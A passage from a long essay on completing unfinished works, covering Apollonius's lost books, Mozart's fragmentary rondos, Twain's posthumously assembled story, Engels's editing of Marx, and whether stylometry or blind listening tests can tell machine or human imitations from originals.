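$$D^2=(x-a)^2+cx=\left(x-a+\frac{c}{2}\right)^2+ac-\frac{c^2}{4}$$

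The distance is smallest when $x = a - c/2$. If $a$ is less than $c/2$, the curve has no such point and its tip is nearest. Apollonius and Viviani worked without algebra, but anyone who answers this question correctly must reach this answer. Two geometers who start from the words "maxima and minima" will therefore agree about many theorems, whether or not one has insight into the other. Agreement on such points shows that Viviani was competent.

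Points away from the axis are a better test because the problem is much harder there. The shortest and longest lines from a point to the curve meet it at right angles. Some points have only one such line to a parabola, and others have three. The boundary between the two regions is a curve called the evolute, which in modern notation is $27cy^2 = 16(x-c/2)^3$. Thomas Heath's *From Aristarchus to Diophantus* says that Apollonius's results lead immediately to the evolute of all three kinds of conic, and that his book is almost wholly original. Someone could write a sound treatise on maxima and minima without reaching these results.

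It is unclear from either verdict whether Viviani got this far. Both books are in print, so a patient geometer could find out. Natucci's account shows only one definite difference. Viviani's appendix solves a problem that Fermat had set Torricelli, to find the point in a triangle whose distances from the three corners have the smallest sum. The problem is about minima, but it dates from the seventeenth century and has nothing to do with the *Conics*.

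The text that readers compared with Viviani's was also a poor standard for judging his. The Florentine manuscript was a paraphrase, and Brigaglia calls it "heavily manipulated by its Arabic editor". Borelli wrote in August 1658 that he could in good conscience call the translation his own, because the manuscript was so faulty that he had to find the proofs before he could use it. Similarities between Viviani's proofs and the printed ones may therefore reflect the habits of two Italian geometers of the same generation. The copy in Leiden was a better source. It was translated directly from the Greek in the ninth century for the Banū Mūsā, three brothers in Baghdad. Its owner, Jacobus Golius, never published it, and the English astronomer Edmond Halley didn't print a Latin version until 1710.

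Even this version is not quite Apollonius's own text. Book IV survives both in Greek and in the Banū Mūsā translation, so scholars can compare the two. The Greek has 57 propositions and the Arabic 53, two of the Arabic ones are not in the Greek, and some of the proofs differ. Book V may have changed in similar ways, but no Greek text of it survives for comparison.

Maurolico's version raises similar difficulties. The real Book VI defines two conics as equal if one fits exactly over the other, and shows that two parabolas are equal when they have the same $c$. It also proves that all parabolas are similar, but Archimedes had stated this before Apollonius, so a restorer who knew Archimedes would get it right without any insight into the lost book. Matching the restriction to right cones would be stronger evidence of insight, because that restriction departs from the usual practice in the earlier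 books.

### Book VIII

The eighth book of Apollonius's *Conics* has never been found. It had probably disappeared before the ninth century, since according to the Leiden copy, the Greek manuscript used for the Arabic translation lacked it. Brigaglia reports that Rashed finds no reliable testimony about its contents. Two able mathematicians have nevertheless tried to reconstruct it. Ibn al-Haytham, who worked in the tenth and eleventh centuries, wrote one version, and Halley included another in his edition of 1710. Halley almost certainly did not know of Ibn al-Haytham's attempt, whose only known manuscript was found around 1970.

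Both men had a strong hint, because Apollonius wrote in the letter that opens Book VII that its theorems would be much needed for the problems of Book VIII. Ibn al-Haytham included problems that make this plausible. One is to find a diameter $d$ of an ellipse (a chord through its centre) for which $d + c$ equals a given length $k$. Here $c = d'^2/d$, the counterpart of the $c$ of the parabola, and $d'$ is the diameter parallel to the tangents at the ends of $d$.

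If the ellipse has a long axis $A$ and a short axis $B$, then $d^2 + d'^2$ always equals $A^2 + B^2$, and so

$$d + c = \frac{d^2+d'^2}{d} = \frac{A^2+B^2}{d}$$

The diameter must therefore be $(A^2+B^2)/k$. Since no diameter is longer than $A$ or shorter than $B$, a solution exists only if $k$ lies between $(A^2+B^2)/A$ and $(A^2+B^2)/B$. Book VII supplies limits of this kind, so the problem fits Apollonius's description well.

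The fit with Book VII supports the general subject chosen in both reconstructions, and it is the strongest evidence anyone is likely to have. It can't establish which problems Apollonius chose, in what order, or how he solved them, because many selections would use Book VII equally well. Brigaglia observes that Book VII is hard to understand without the book it prepares for. Using a reconstruction of Book VIII to explain Book VII, and then using Book VII to support the reconstruction, is circular.

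### A piano rondo without its last leaves

Mozart wrote the date 19 October 1782 on the score of a rondo for piano and orchestra, K. 386. By the time his widow's second husband, Georg Nikolaus Nissen, went through the manuscripts, the last leaves were gone, and Nissen wrote "the end is missing" on the first page. The English composer William Sterndale Bennett bought the remaining leaves in the 1830s. Bennett's former teacher Cipriani Potter arranged the piece for solo piano and published it in 1837 or 1838, with an ending of his own.

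Potter advertised his version as arranged "from the Original Score in the Authors own hand writing". Töpel explains in *Konzert-Rondo in A*, an edition of Potter's arrangement, that this was true up to bar 224. Potter invented the rest because he had nothing of Mozart's to follow.

In March 1980 the scholar Alan Tyson found the missing leaves in the British Library, bound into a volume of music by Süssmayr. Mozart's ending runs from bar 225 to bar 269, which is 45 bars, and includes a place for a cadenza, a showpiece for the soloist, in bar 243. According to *Rondo in A major, K.386*, an entry in the online score library IMSLP, Potter's ending stops at bar 252, after only 28 bars. Length is a crude measure, and a shorter ending may still be in good style, but it is one of the few features of an ending that can be checked without relying on taste. Potter's ending was more than a third shorter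 than Mozart's, even though he had the preceding 224 bars to work from.

Bennett later cut up the manuscript and gave leaves away, and several have vanished. No part of Mozart's manuscript is known today for 75 of the 269 bars, so editors depend on Potter's piano arrangement alone for those. Alfred Einstein, who prepared an early modern edition, could find only two leaves. Charles Mackerras and Paul Badura-Skoda had several more for their 1963 version, and Tyson's 1989 edition still needed a partial reconstruction by Mackerras, as the Bodleian Libraries' *Mozart facsimile editions 2 (Rondo)* records. By then editors had the ending, which Potter never saw, but they still lacked much of the middle that he had worked from.

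Two cut fragments that surfaced around 2005 made it possible to check Potter's copying against Mozart's original. The Juilliard Manuscript Collection's *Rondo for Piano and Orchestra, K. 386 in A Major. Fragments* says they contain only part of the staves, from bars 105 to 110, 116 to 119 and 133 to 135. IMSLP reports that Potter's arrangement differs from Mozart's score in several ways around bar 105, and that the fragments contain music missing from both versions in the standard collected edition. Some of these differences may come from arranging orchestral music for two hands. Still, Potter said he was copying, and nobody could detect his changes until part of the original reappeared.

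Tyson found the rondo's last leaves among Süssmayr's music, so pages by Mozart could end up there and go unrecognised for well over a century. This makes it a little easier to believe that Mozart left a sketch for the Requiem's Sanctus that has since been lost, though whoever bound the volume may have put the leaves there long after Süssmayr's death.

### A horn rondo with a gap that nobody noticed

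Mozart drafted the Rondo for horn, K. 371, on 21 March 1781, writing out the solo part and only some of the accompaniment. Until the 1990s every edition and recording followed a manuscript of sixteen pages and 219 bars, according to *Draft of Concert rondo for horn and orchestra, K. 371*, the catalogue entry of the Morgan Library in New York, which owns those pages. Then a folded sheet with four more pages and 60 more bars was found. It belongs near the beginning, after bar 26 or 27 depending on how one counts.

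Sources give different dates for the discovery. The Morgan says that the four pages joined the others in 1989. James Nicholas, in a foreword quoted by Horn Matters' *News Flash from 1990*, writes that a private collector auctioned them in 1990. The discovery was probably in 1989, since Tyson described the sheet in an article that September. The musicologist Marie Rolf announced it to a Mozart congress in February 1991.

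The players and editors of the short version thought it was complete when more than a fifth of the piece was missing. Jeurissen (1991), in *Mozart's Very First Horn Concerto*, says that musicians considered it "oddly structured and atypical for Mozart", but that no one suspected a sheet was missing. They put the oddity down to Mozart instead. Nicholas thinks chance helped to hide the loss, because the music on either side of the gap happens to join up plausibly.

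In a rondo of this type, a main theme returns several times with contrasting episodes in between. The first episode is normally in the dominant, the key five steps above the home key, and comes back towards the end in the home key. The short version had this later return but not the earlier passage in the dominant. The missing sheet supplies that passage in B flat major, the dominant of E flat. Anyone who had trusted the usual plan could have predicted from the short version that something was missing and roughly what it was.

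Editors of the Requiem face the same choice over the odd features of Süssmayr's Osanna, which may point to a lost sketch or to a weak composer. In the horn rondo, the oddity came from a missing sheet, which nobody had suspected. This one case supports looking for a gap before blaming the author, but it doesn't show how often a gap will be the right explanation.

The new pages left much of the accompaniment undecided. Jeurissen and the record producer Erik Smith both worked on it around the time of the announcement, and Jeurissen says he made completely different decisions from Smith in some places. But he was able to rebuild two bars of the bass line from a comparable passage on the rediscovered sheet.

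Jeurissen also made a prediction that has not yet been tested. Another draft for horn and orchestra, K. 370b, was probably the first movement of the same concerto. In 1856 Mozart's son Carl Thomas cut up much of it to give away as relics, and 127 bars survive. The collected edition prints the pieces in an order that leaves out the development, the middle section where a composer works over the themes. Jeurissen calls the result "monstrous" and argues that a sheet has been lost at this point. The development he wrote is in G minor. If the sheet turns up, it will show whether there was a development, which he has good reason to expect, and whether it was in that key, which is much more of a guess.

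### What so few cases can support

Three cases are far too few to estimate how often completers get things right. Even if we generously counted Maurolico, Viviani and Potter as successes, a method that worked only 37 per cent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding three times in a row, since $0.37^3$ is about 0.05. The three cases also aren't independent, because Maurolico and Viviani both worked from Apollonius's hints about Book V, and Viviani could have read Maurolico's version before he published his own.

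These cases are also unusually easy. Competent geometers tend to reach the same theorems. Potter had five-sixths of the piece, knew exactly where it broke off and had to supply only the end. Someone who completes a symphony from sketches has none of these advantages.

For this reason, we learn more about unfinished works from the failures than from the successes. Viviani may well have come close to Apollonius, but this is weak evidence of anyone's chances with Mahler's orchestration or Wallace's chapter order. Potter was a trained musician with 224 bars to guide him, and he still misjudged the length of the ending by 17 bars, so a completer with 16 bars of sketch shouldn't expect to do better. Mydorge's mistake also applies to unfinished works, because he had the real text in front of him and rejected it for being unlike its author.

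## Can experts or measurements tell a completion from the original?

Mydorge knew conics well and still rejected a genuine book by Apollonius. Expert readers have also made the opposite mistake, accepting a text as an author's own when other people had put it together.

### Twain's *The Mysterious Stranger*

Mark Twain worked on a story about a supernatural visitor between 1897 and 1908 and left three manuscript versions. In 1916, six years after his death, Harper & Brothers published *The Mysterious Stranger* under his name. Albert Bigelow Paine, Twain's literary executor, and Frederick Duneka, an editor at Harper, had made the book from the earliest version, which has no ending. Without telling readers, they cut about a quarter of it, transferred a wicked priest's misdeeds to an astrologer who was not in that version, and attached a last chapter that Twain had written for a different one.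 For nearly half a century critics discussed the book as Twain's, and they often quoted its ending, in which the visitor explains that life is only a dream.

John S. Tuckey exposed the patchwork in *Mark Twain and Little Satan* (1963). He dated the manuscripts by their paper, ink and handwriting, and by the events they mention. He found that Paine had used the first version, but that the famous ending belonged to the last. In the manuscript of that chapter, the visitor is named 44 and the narrator August, and the editors had changed the names to match the rest of their book. Bernard DeVoto, who took charge of Twain's papers in 1938, had access to the same manuscripts, but he put the versions in the wrong order and concluded from the published one that Twain had finally written his way out of despair.

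DeVoto was an expert on Twain, but his knowledge of Twain's style was of little use here because Twain had written nearly all the sentences. Paine and Duneka had mostly changed which passages were included and in what order, as Jenks later did with *The Garden of Eden*. Only the documents could show that the last chapter came from another story.

### How stylometry works

Stylometry, the statistical measurement of style, would have failed in the same way, because Twain did write the ending. It is better suited to questions about who wrote a passage. *Music, Complexity, Information* (2008) describes programs that classify literary texts by combining measures such as grammar, patterns over long stretches of text and the frequency of particular words.

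The best-known method for words is Delta, which the Australian scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002. It has four steps:

1. Collect texts by each candidate author and list the words that are most frequent in the whole collection, such as "the", "and" and "of". Writers use these words without much thought, whatever the subject.
2. Work out what share of each candidate's words, and of the disputed text's words, each listed word makes up.
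3. Divide the difference between the two shares by how much the word's share usually varies from text to text, so that "the" doesn't swamp less common words.
4. Average the results over all the listed words.

If $f_i$ is the share of word $i$ in a text, $\sigma_i$ its usual variation and $n$ the number of listed words, the distance between a disputed text $D$ and a candidate $A$ is

$$\Delta(D,A)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|f_i(D)-f_i(A)\right|}{\sigma_i}$$

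If "the" makes up 6 per cent of a candidate's words and 5 per cent of the disputed text, and its share usually varies by half a percentage point, the word contributes 2 to the sum. The candidate with the smallest average is the most likely author among those on the list.

For music, a program can read the score as a string of symbols and count pitches, intervals, chords, rhythms or short sequences of notes. Some researchers instead turn the score into a grid of pitch against time and give the grid to a neural network (Simonetta, 2025, *Style-based Composer Identification and Attribution of Symbolic Music Scores*). Both kinds of program learn from pieces whose composers are known. Researchers should keep some of those pieces out of the training, check whether the program names their composers correctly, and only then try it on the disputed piece. *Music, Complexity, Information* explains that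 attributing music is harder than attributing text because notes have no fixed meanings, so music can vary more freely, and because it is difficult to say which features make a composer recognisable.

Short passages are hard to judge in both fields. If a writer uses "the" for a share $p$ of all words, the share in a passage of $n$ words typically varies by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, treating the words as independent. For $p=0.06$ and $n=100$ this is 2.4 percentage points, so the same writer could easily use "the" twice in one 100-word passage and ten times in the next. Delta needs far more than 100 words to give a stable result. Mozart left only eight bars of the Lacrimosa, and most of the passages editors dispute in the Requiem are also short.

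### How reliable the attributions are

Simonetta reviewed 58 peer-reviewed papers on identifying composers from scores and sorted their 88 experiments by how well the researchers had tested their programs. He rated the testing good in 27, questionable in 21 and unreliable in 40. The median experiment used only 251 pieces.

Many of the unreliable experiments used a misleading measure of success. Suppose a collection holds 90 fugues by Bach and 10 by his pupil Johann Ludwig Krebs. A program that always answers "Bach" is right 90 per cent of the time, even though it cannot tell the two composers apart. Simonetta recommends balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each composer. Here that is $(100+0)/2 = 50$ per cent, the same as tossing a coin. Only 33 of the 58 papers reported this figure or gave enough information to work it out.

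Researchers have tried these programs on just three real disputes, with mixed results:

- **Josquin Desprez.** More than 200 works by this Renaissance composer are doubtful. The first study gave all of them composers, using a program whose balanced accuracy was 50 per cent. A later program reached 77 per cent in choosing among six composers.
- **Lennon and McCartney.** A program that learned from 70 Beatles songs was right in 76 per cent of its test cases. Simonetta considers the authorship of the eight disputed songs or parts of songs still open.
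- **Bach.** A program that achieved more than 90 per cent in a well-designed test supports giving a group of keyboard fugues to Krebs instead of Bach. This is the most convincing of the three, but the researchers themselves said that someone outside their list of candidates might have written the fugues.

Every program in the survey has that last weakness, because each must choose from a fixed list of composers even if the real author isn't on it. For Mozart's Requiem the list would probably be Mozart, Süssmayr and Eybler, but nobody knows who wrote the doubling parts of the Kyrie. Simonetta suggests using programs that can report when a piece is unlike anything they have learned from, which would be an improvement.

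A program that seems to recognise a composer may also be recognising only a period or genre. In *Composer2Vec*, Nishio and Ichikawa (2026) trained a neural network to continue melodies by 124 composers and gave it no information about them except who had written each melody. The network nevertheless arranged the composers roughly by date, and the main axis separating them had an absolute correlation of 0.88 with their years of birth. Süssmayr was only ten years younger than Mozart, so a program that relies mainly on period would have trouble telling them apart.

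Personal habits can also be measured. *Symmetric Structure and Motivic Transformation in Melodies, Phrases, and Themes* (2026) examines how composers treat a short motif when it returns, including how often they move it higher or lower and how often they turn it upside down. The composer's identity explains between 7 and 17 per cent of the variation in those two habits, and the period explains at most 2 per cent. This is encouraging for attribution, but more than 80 per cent of the variation has other causes, so one such habit would be weak evidence about who wrote a single piece.

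The string quartets of Haydn and Mozart are a good test of whether a program can tell apart two composers of the same period. *Where Does Haydn End and Mozart Begin?* (2018) notes that the two knew each other's music well and sometimes wrote for the same patrons. On a standard collection of 107 movements, programs in the better-run experiments in Simonetta's survey identify the composer correctly about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. That is impressive, but they still get at least one movement in ten wrong, and the Sanctus is much shorter than a quartet movement, so it gives a program less evidence.

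A completion should be even harder to tell from Mozart's work than Haydn's music is, because Haydn was not trying to sound like Mozart. A program trained on Süssmayr's own church music learns his usual style, but he had good reason to imitate Mozart in the Requiem. A high score on ordinary works therefore doesn't show that a program can detect imitation. To show that, researchers would have to test it on known imitations.

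A program also can't settle an argument between listeners about how much a piece sounds like Mozart. Ens and Pasquier (2020), in *Quantifying Musical Style*, call human judgements of similarity the gold standard, and prefer computer measures mainly because they are easier to repeat and can handle more music. A program tuned to agree with listeners will tend to share their mistakes.

### Three continuations of the Lacrimosa

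Li (2026), in *Süssmayr's Heirs*, applies measurement to completions directly. This paper from a workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, treats human and machine completers alike and asks which features every legitimate continuation of a piece would keep. Li calls such features composition-invariant. If $p(c)$ is the probability that the composer's style gives to a continuation $c$, then a feature $F$ is invariant when

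$$p(c)>0 \;\Rightarrow\; c \text{ has } F$$

for every continuation $c$. The invariant features form a "kernel" that makes a passage belong to the composer's voice. Around it lies a "cloud" of features that are legitimate but optional, and everything else is out of style. This resembles the distinction between what Mozart would have done, might have done and would not have done. Setting the word "Amen" at the end of the Lacrimosa would belong to the kernel. Setting it as a fugue would presumably belong to the cloud.

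The definition is clear but difficult to apply, because nobody has a list of the continuations that Mozart's style allowed. An analyst has to infer the list from his surviving works, and even a feature that appears in all of them may be something he was about to give up. Neural networks raise a different problem because they usually give every possible next note at least a tiny probability. Hardly any feature would be invariant if the definition were read literally, so the analyst has to choose a minimum probability for a continuation to count.

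Li applies two measures to Mozart's opening of the Lacrimosa, Süssmayr's continuation, and a continuation by Suno V5, a commercial program that generates music recordings. *Süssmayr's Heirs* uses the Kyrie of the Requiem as a baseline for how much Mozart's own writing varied. This is sensible, since Süssmayr's continuation might differ from the opening no more than other passages by Mozart do.

The Kyrie is an awkward choice, though. It is a fugue, while the choir in the Lacrimosa mostly sings chords together, and Mozart wrote only the Kyrie's voices and bass. A difference between the two movements may therefore come from the type of piece or from the other musicians who worked on the Kyrie. The comparison also covers only one movement, with eight bars by Mozart, and Li is the paper's sole author and works at a small company, Veyra. Until other people have tried the method on more music,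 the paper is best treated as a proposal for how to measure completions.

### Dennett's answers and a machine's

A blind test hides who wrote each text or piece and asks people to pick out the author's. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), by Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, reports the test closest to the case of an emulated researcher. They took GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and trained it further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and kept four of the model's answers to each without choosing the best. For each question, participants had to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

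The researchers expected experts on Dennett to tell his own answers from the machine's about 80 per cent of the time. The 25 experts managed 51 per cent, and readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. Ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own.

The experts recognised Dennett far more often than they would have by chance, and the model was weak by present standards. But the questions were easy for an imitator, because they covered topics such as free will and belief on which Dennett had published for decades. The test shows that a model could restate his positions in something like his voice, but it can't show how the model would have handled a problem that Dennett had never considered.

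Imitators have improved since then. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked graduates and students of creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in short passages, and had AI models do the same. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, the experts judged its passages closer to the author's style than the human ones, with an odds ratio of about 8. The experts were choosing between imitations, so the study shows which better matched an author's style, but the author might have written something quite different in that style.

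### Blind tests of machine-made music

Peracha trained a neural network on 344 of Bach's chorales, his short hymn settings for four voices, and used it to compose 500 new ones. *JS Fake Chorales* (Peracha, 2021) describes an online test in which each participant heard a real chorale for reference, then a second piece, and had to say whether Bach or the machine had composed the second. Guessing would be right half the time. The test included all 500 pieces, good or bad, and participants heard every piece complete on the same synthesised piano. About 446 people gave 6,810 answers.

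| Participants' own description of their musical training | Real chorales they took for Bach | Machine chorales they took for Bach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 41.4% |
| Some, without qualifications | 47.2% | 44.6% |
| School qualification | 52.4% | 44.1% |
| First degree in music | 37.1% | 38.5% |
| Postgraduate degree in music | 45.1% | 35.9% |
| Postgraduate degree specialising in Bach | 54.2% | 51.2% |
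| Everyone | 47.6% | 42.7% |

Participants tended to suspect a machine, and attributed even Bach's own chorales to it slightly more than half the time. The gap between the bottom two figures is too large to be due to chance, so as a group they could hear some difference. The self-described Bach specialists did no better than the others, but nobody checked their degrees. About two-thirds of the participants were workers from an online platform, who had to get ten answers right to be paid.

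Genuine music can fail such tests because it sounds strange. In *AI-Composed Music & Imagined Narratives*, listeners thought a short piece by Mozart was more likely to be by a human and one by Schoenberg was more likely to be by a computer. They were probably judging how familiar the music sounded, which is also how Mydorge went wrong about Apollonius.

Newer tests usually have listeners rate the continuations themselves, not their closeness to the original. In *BEAT* (2026), listeners hear four bars of a piece followed by several machine continuations and the real one, and rate each for coherence, plausibility and overall quality. In *ViTex* (2026), 31 listeners rate continuations of six pieces, including the real ones, partly for how well they keep to the style of the first two bars. Both studies have a real continuation to compare with, as Mahler's editors never did, but use it only as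 one more item to rate. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues explain in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) that a generated piece usually has no single correct version to match. They add that researchers test in such different ways that comparing results across studies is essentially impossible.

A single hearing may also make machine-generated music seem better than it is. In *ComposeOn Academy* (2025), users said that Suno's music sounded rich at first but less logical after several hearings, and one compared it to randomly assembled pieces. The study comes from the makers of a competing program, so its criticism of Suno should be read with some caution, but repeated listening could plausibly expose flaws in any imitation.

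### Florence Price's songs

In *The Florence Price Art Song Dataset and Piano Accompaniment Generator*, He, Malandro and Shadle (2025) tried to imitate Florence Price, a composer whose music few people know well. Price, who died in 1953, wrote more than 130 songs and arrangements for voice and piano, five of which are incomplete. The researchers further trained a general music model on 112 of these works so that it could write a piano part for any melody. For comparison, they trained a second copy on about 1,250 songs by nineteenth-century composers.

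They then chose ten of Price's melodies and ten popular ones, and each model wrote seven accompaniments to every melody. For each of Price's melodies, they used a version of the model that had not been trained on that song. Two judges heard the accompaniments in pairs, one from each model, without knowing which was which, and picked the one that better reflected Price's style. They preferred the Price model's accompaniment in 82 of 137 comparisons for her own melodies (60 per cent) and in 99 of 137 for the popular ones (72 per cent), where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

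The judges were two of the paper's three authors, because the researchers thought it would be difficult to find anyone else who knew the songs. They listened blind, so they couldn't favour their own model, but one of them had transcribed every song in the collection. They may have picked up on features of it that an outside expert on Price would consider unimportant. The judges found the Price model's accompaniments more like Price than the other model's, but they also heard more mistakes in them. By their count, 46 per cent were free of errors, against 57 per cent for the other model.

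Price's own piano parts survive for the ten melodies, but the listening test left them out. The researchers compare the models with Price in one example, the song *Rhapsody*. In its ninth bar, Price and the model trained on other composers both harmonised the melody in F sharp major, while the Price model chose B flat major. He and colleagues find the B flat encouraging because Price liked surprising harmonies, although in this bar the imitation that sounded more like Price was further from what she wrote.

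One bar proves little about the models, but it distinguishes Price's manner from her actual choices, which the listening test could not do. A test of likeness favors whatever is typical of an author, even where the author wrote something unusual. Comparing all 70 accompaniments for Price's melodies with her own piano parts would show whether training on her songs brought the model closer to her choices or only to her manner.

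### Machine completions of Schubert and Beethoven

In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei presented AI-assisted versions of the two missing movements of Schubert's Eighth Symphony, the "Unfinished". According to *Roll Over, Beethoven*, its engineers trained a model on about 90 pieces by Schubert and on music by composers who had influenced him. A human composer then cleaned up the output, arranged it in sections and orchestrated it. Goetz Richter, a violinist who teaches in Sydney, concluded in *The Conversation* that, if this was a guide, AI posed no threat to composers.

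A machine completion of Beethoven's Tenth followed in 2021. AIhub's *How a team of musicologists and computer scientists completed Beethoven's unfinished 10th* (2021) describes the starting material as some musical notes and a handful of ideas. In 1988, the musicologist Barry Cooper had combined 250 bars of sketches into a first movement that he considered faithful to Beethoven. When he heard an early excerpt of the machine's version in 2019, he told the news agency AFP that it did not sound remotely like a convincing reconstruction of what Beethoven intended, though further work might improve it. The Beethoven biographer Jan Swafford dismissed the finished version in the magazine *VAN*.

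Neither verdict was blind, since the critics knew that a machine had been involved and Cooper had a rival version to defend. It is also hard to say what they were judging, because people had edited the Schubert heavily and *Roll Over, Beethoven* considers it unclear how much the other team had changed the Beethoven. Beethoven's sketches provide a better argument against both projects. Gotham (2022), in *Beethoven X Es könnte sein*, a paper from the Beethoven project itself, points out that famous works come to seem inevitable, while the sketches are full of changes of mind and paths Beethoven didn't take. A model that learns from finished scores is given only the options he kept, so it has little evidence of how he chose them over the alternatives.

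### Why passing is not the same as being faithful

Whether a completion passes depends partly on who is listening. The same machine-composed chorales passed more often with people who had a school qualification than with people who had a postgraduate degree in music. Fidelity to what the author wrote or would have written can't change with the audience.

A pass can also be very weak evidence. Participants took real chorales for Bach's 47.6 per cent of the time and machine chorales 42.7 per cent of the time. When one of them says "Bach", this multiplies the odds that the piece is real by

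$$\frac{0.476}{0.427}\approx 1.11$$

so a piece with an even chance of being Bach's rises to about 53 per cent. The experts on Dennett were much better judges than that, and they still picked a machine's answer almost half the time.

Even a perfect judge of style could show only that Mozart might have written a particular continuation of the Lacrimosa, which leaves open whether he would have. The machine chorales could be faithful only to Bach's style, because Bach had not started any of them.

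A pupil can imitate a composer's style convincingly without writing what the composer would have written. Collins, Laney and colleagues note in *Developing and evaluating computational models of musical style* that students as well as renowned composers write in the style of others. If the programs are right about Krebs, he imitated his teacher, Bach, well enough for people to take his fugues for Bach's, but that doesn't mean Bach would have written those particular fugues. Similarly, Süssmayr and Eybler could each have passed a blind test on the orchestration of some bar in the Sequence of Mozart's Requiem, but where their parts differ, at least one of them departed from what Mozart would have written.

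The gap matters more for a philosopher than for a composer, because people consult a philosopher for conclusions. A pupil can master a teacher's vocabulary, favourite examples and ways of dismissing an objection, and still accept a conclusion the teacher would have rejected. Dennett could judge the machine's answers himself. He told *Vice* that he would endorse a few of the best without further ado, and that a few others got his views wrong. His judgement was better evidence of fidelity than any expert's guess, but he died in April 2024, so no one can ask for it now.

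## What happened when the unfinished work was a theory or a proof?

A theory or theorem is true or false whoever states it, so anyone who completes one must get it right as well as be faithful to the author. An orchestration of Mahler's Tenth, by contrast, is neither true nor false. An emulated researcher's answers also have to be judged for both correctness and fidelity. Dennett could say whether a machine had got his views right, but that did not make those views true.

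Around 1637 the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that $x^n+y^n=z^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. He added that he had a marvellous proof, which the margin was too narrow to hold. Nobody has found it. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, after repairing a gap in his first version with Richard Taylor. He proved a result about elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation. Others had already shown that this result would imply Fermat's claim. Wiles's proof settles the theorem, but it relies on twentieth-century mathematics throughout, so it is surely not the one Fermat thought he had. Most mathematicians suspect that Fermat made a mistake. His surviving letters mention only the cases of cubes and fourth powers, and the one relevant proof he left deals with fourth powers.

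Viviani reached some of Apollonius's theorems, though not necessarily by the same route. A faithful text can also be wrong, a problem Friedrich Engels faced when he edited the third volume of Karl Marx's *Capital* from a rough draft. By contrast, the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan described a new family of functions shortly before he died in 1920, and mathematicians later proved his description correct.

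| | Correct | Not correct |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to what the author wrote | The proof of 2013 that Ramanujan's own examples fit his own description | The edition of Marx's manuscript that prints a formula for interest as Marx wrote it, with his error |
| Departs from what the author wrote, or claimed to have | Wiles's proof of Fermat's theorem; Engels's correction of Marx's formula | Engels's new wording of an example about profit, which made a true statement false |

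If fidelity meant fidelity to what the author intended, Engels's correction would move up a row, since Marx presumably wanted the right formula.

### Engels and the third volume of *Capital*

Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867 and died in 1883. The third volume was to explain how businesses, lenders and landowners share out the profit that workers produce. Marx had drafted it in 1864–65, and told Engels in 1866 that nobody but himself could make it publishable.

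Engels had worked with Marx for about forty years, but he knew surprisingly little about this book. Moseley (2016), in *Introducción a los Manuscritos Económicos de 1864-65 de Marx*, cites an April 1868 letter in which Marx seems to explain its contents to him for the first time. Moseley knows of no later discussion between them, and thinks Marx may have avoided the subject because Engels would have pressed him to finish. Even Marx's request that Engels edit the manuscript came through his daughter Eleanor.

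In his preface to Marx's *Capital Vol. III*, Engels describes a draft whose parts began carefully and became sketchier as they went on. Marx had left only a title for the chapter on how quickly capital turns over, so Engels wrote it himself and put it in brackets. Engels gave a notebook of Marx's equations to Samuel Moore, a friend who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, and built another chapter from Moore's summary.

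The part of Marx's *Capital*, Volume III, on interest and credit was mostly a disorderly mass of notes and extracts. Engels tried three times to fill its gaps, but gave up because the result would not have been "a book by Marx". He decided to arrange what Marx had left and add only what he thought indispensable. Payne, by contrast, composed music to fill the gaps in Elgar's sketches for the Third Symphony.

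Readers could not check how far Engels had kept to his rule until the collected edition of Marx and Engels printed the manuscript, in a volume dated 1992 but published in 1993. The English translation is Historical Materialism's *Marx's Economic Manuscript of 1864-1865* (2015). Vollgraf and Jungnickel's *Marx in Marx's Words?* (2002) compares the manuscript with Engels's version in detail. One of them had helped edit the manuscript, so they had some interest in showing that the manuscript mattered.

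They put the passages that Engels marked as his own at about 6 per cent of the text, and estimate that these make up nine-tenths of his insertions. Engels left only a few sentences exactly as Marx wrote them. He moved passages, turned footnotes into main text and dropped most of Marx's underlining. Marx often put passing thoughts in brackets to consider later. Engels removed many of the brackets, so some doubts and reminders read like settled parts of the argument. Heinrich (1996), in *Engels’ Edition of the Third Volume of Capital and Marx’s Original Manuscript*, counts 34 headings in the manuscript and 92 in the book.

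Some of Engels's changes were plain corrections. Marx wrote the sum a lender gets back as $C + C/i$, where $C$ is the loan and $i$ the rate of interest. Engels changed this to $C + Ci$. On a loan of £100 at 5 per cent, Engels's formula gives £105 and Marx's gives £2,100.

Elsewhere Engels introduced a mistake. Marx had written that £100 used as capital under average conditions yields a profit of 20 per cent. Engels made this a *machine* worth £100 that yields £20. In Marx's theory only labour produces profit, and the rate of profit is

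$$r=\frac{s}{c+v}$$

where $c$ is spending on machines and materials, $v$ is spending on wages, and $s$ is the surplus that the workers produce beyond their wages. Engels had left out the wages. If the workers produce as much surplus as they are paid, a profit of £20 needs £20 of wages, and the rate is $20/(100+20)$, or 16.7 per cent. The Marxist economist Rudolf Hilferding and others quoted the passage without noticing. Vollgraf and Jungnickel admit that Marx was partly to blame, because he returned to the example in careless terms himself. The mistake is one by the standards of Marx's theory, and economists still disagree about whether the theory is right.

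Engels also misjudged the order of some pages. He opened the last part with three fragments and told readers that the third had a gap in it. In 1985 Larissa Miskewitsch and Vitaly Vygodsky showed that the first two form a continuous passage that exactly fills the gap.

### Did Engels change the theory?

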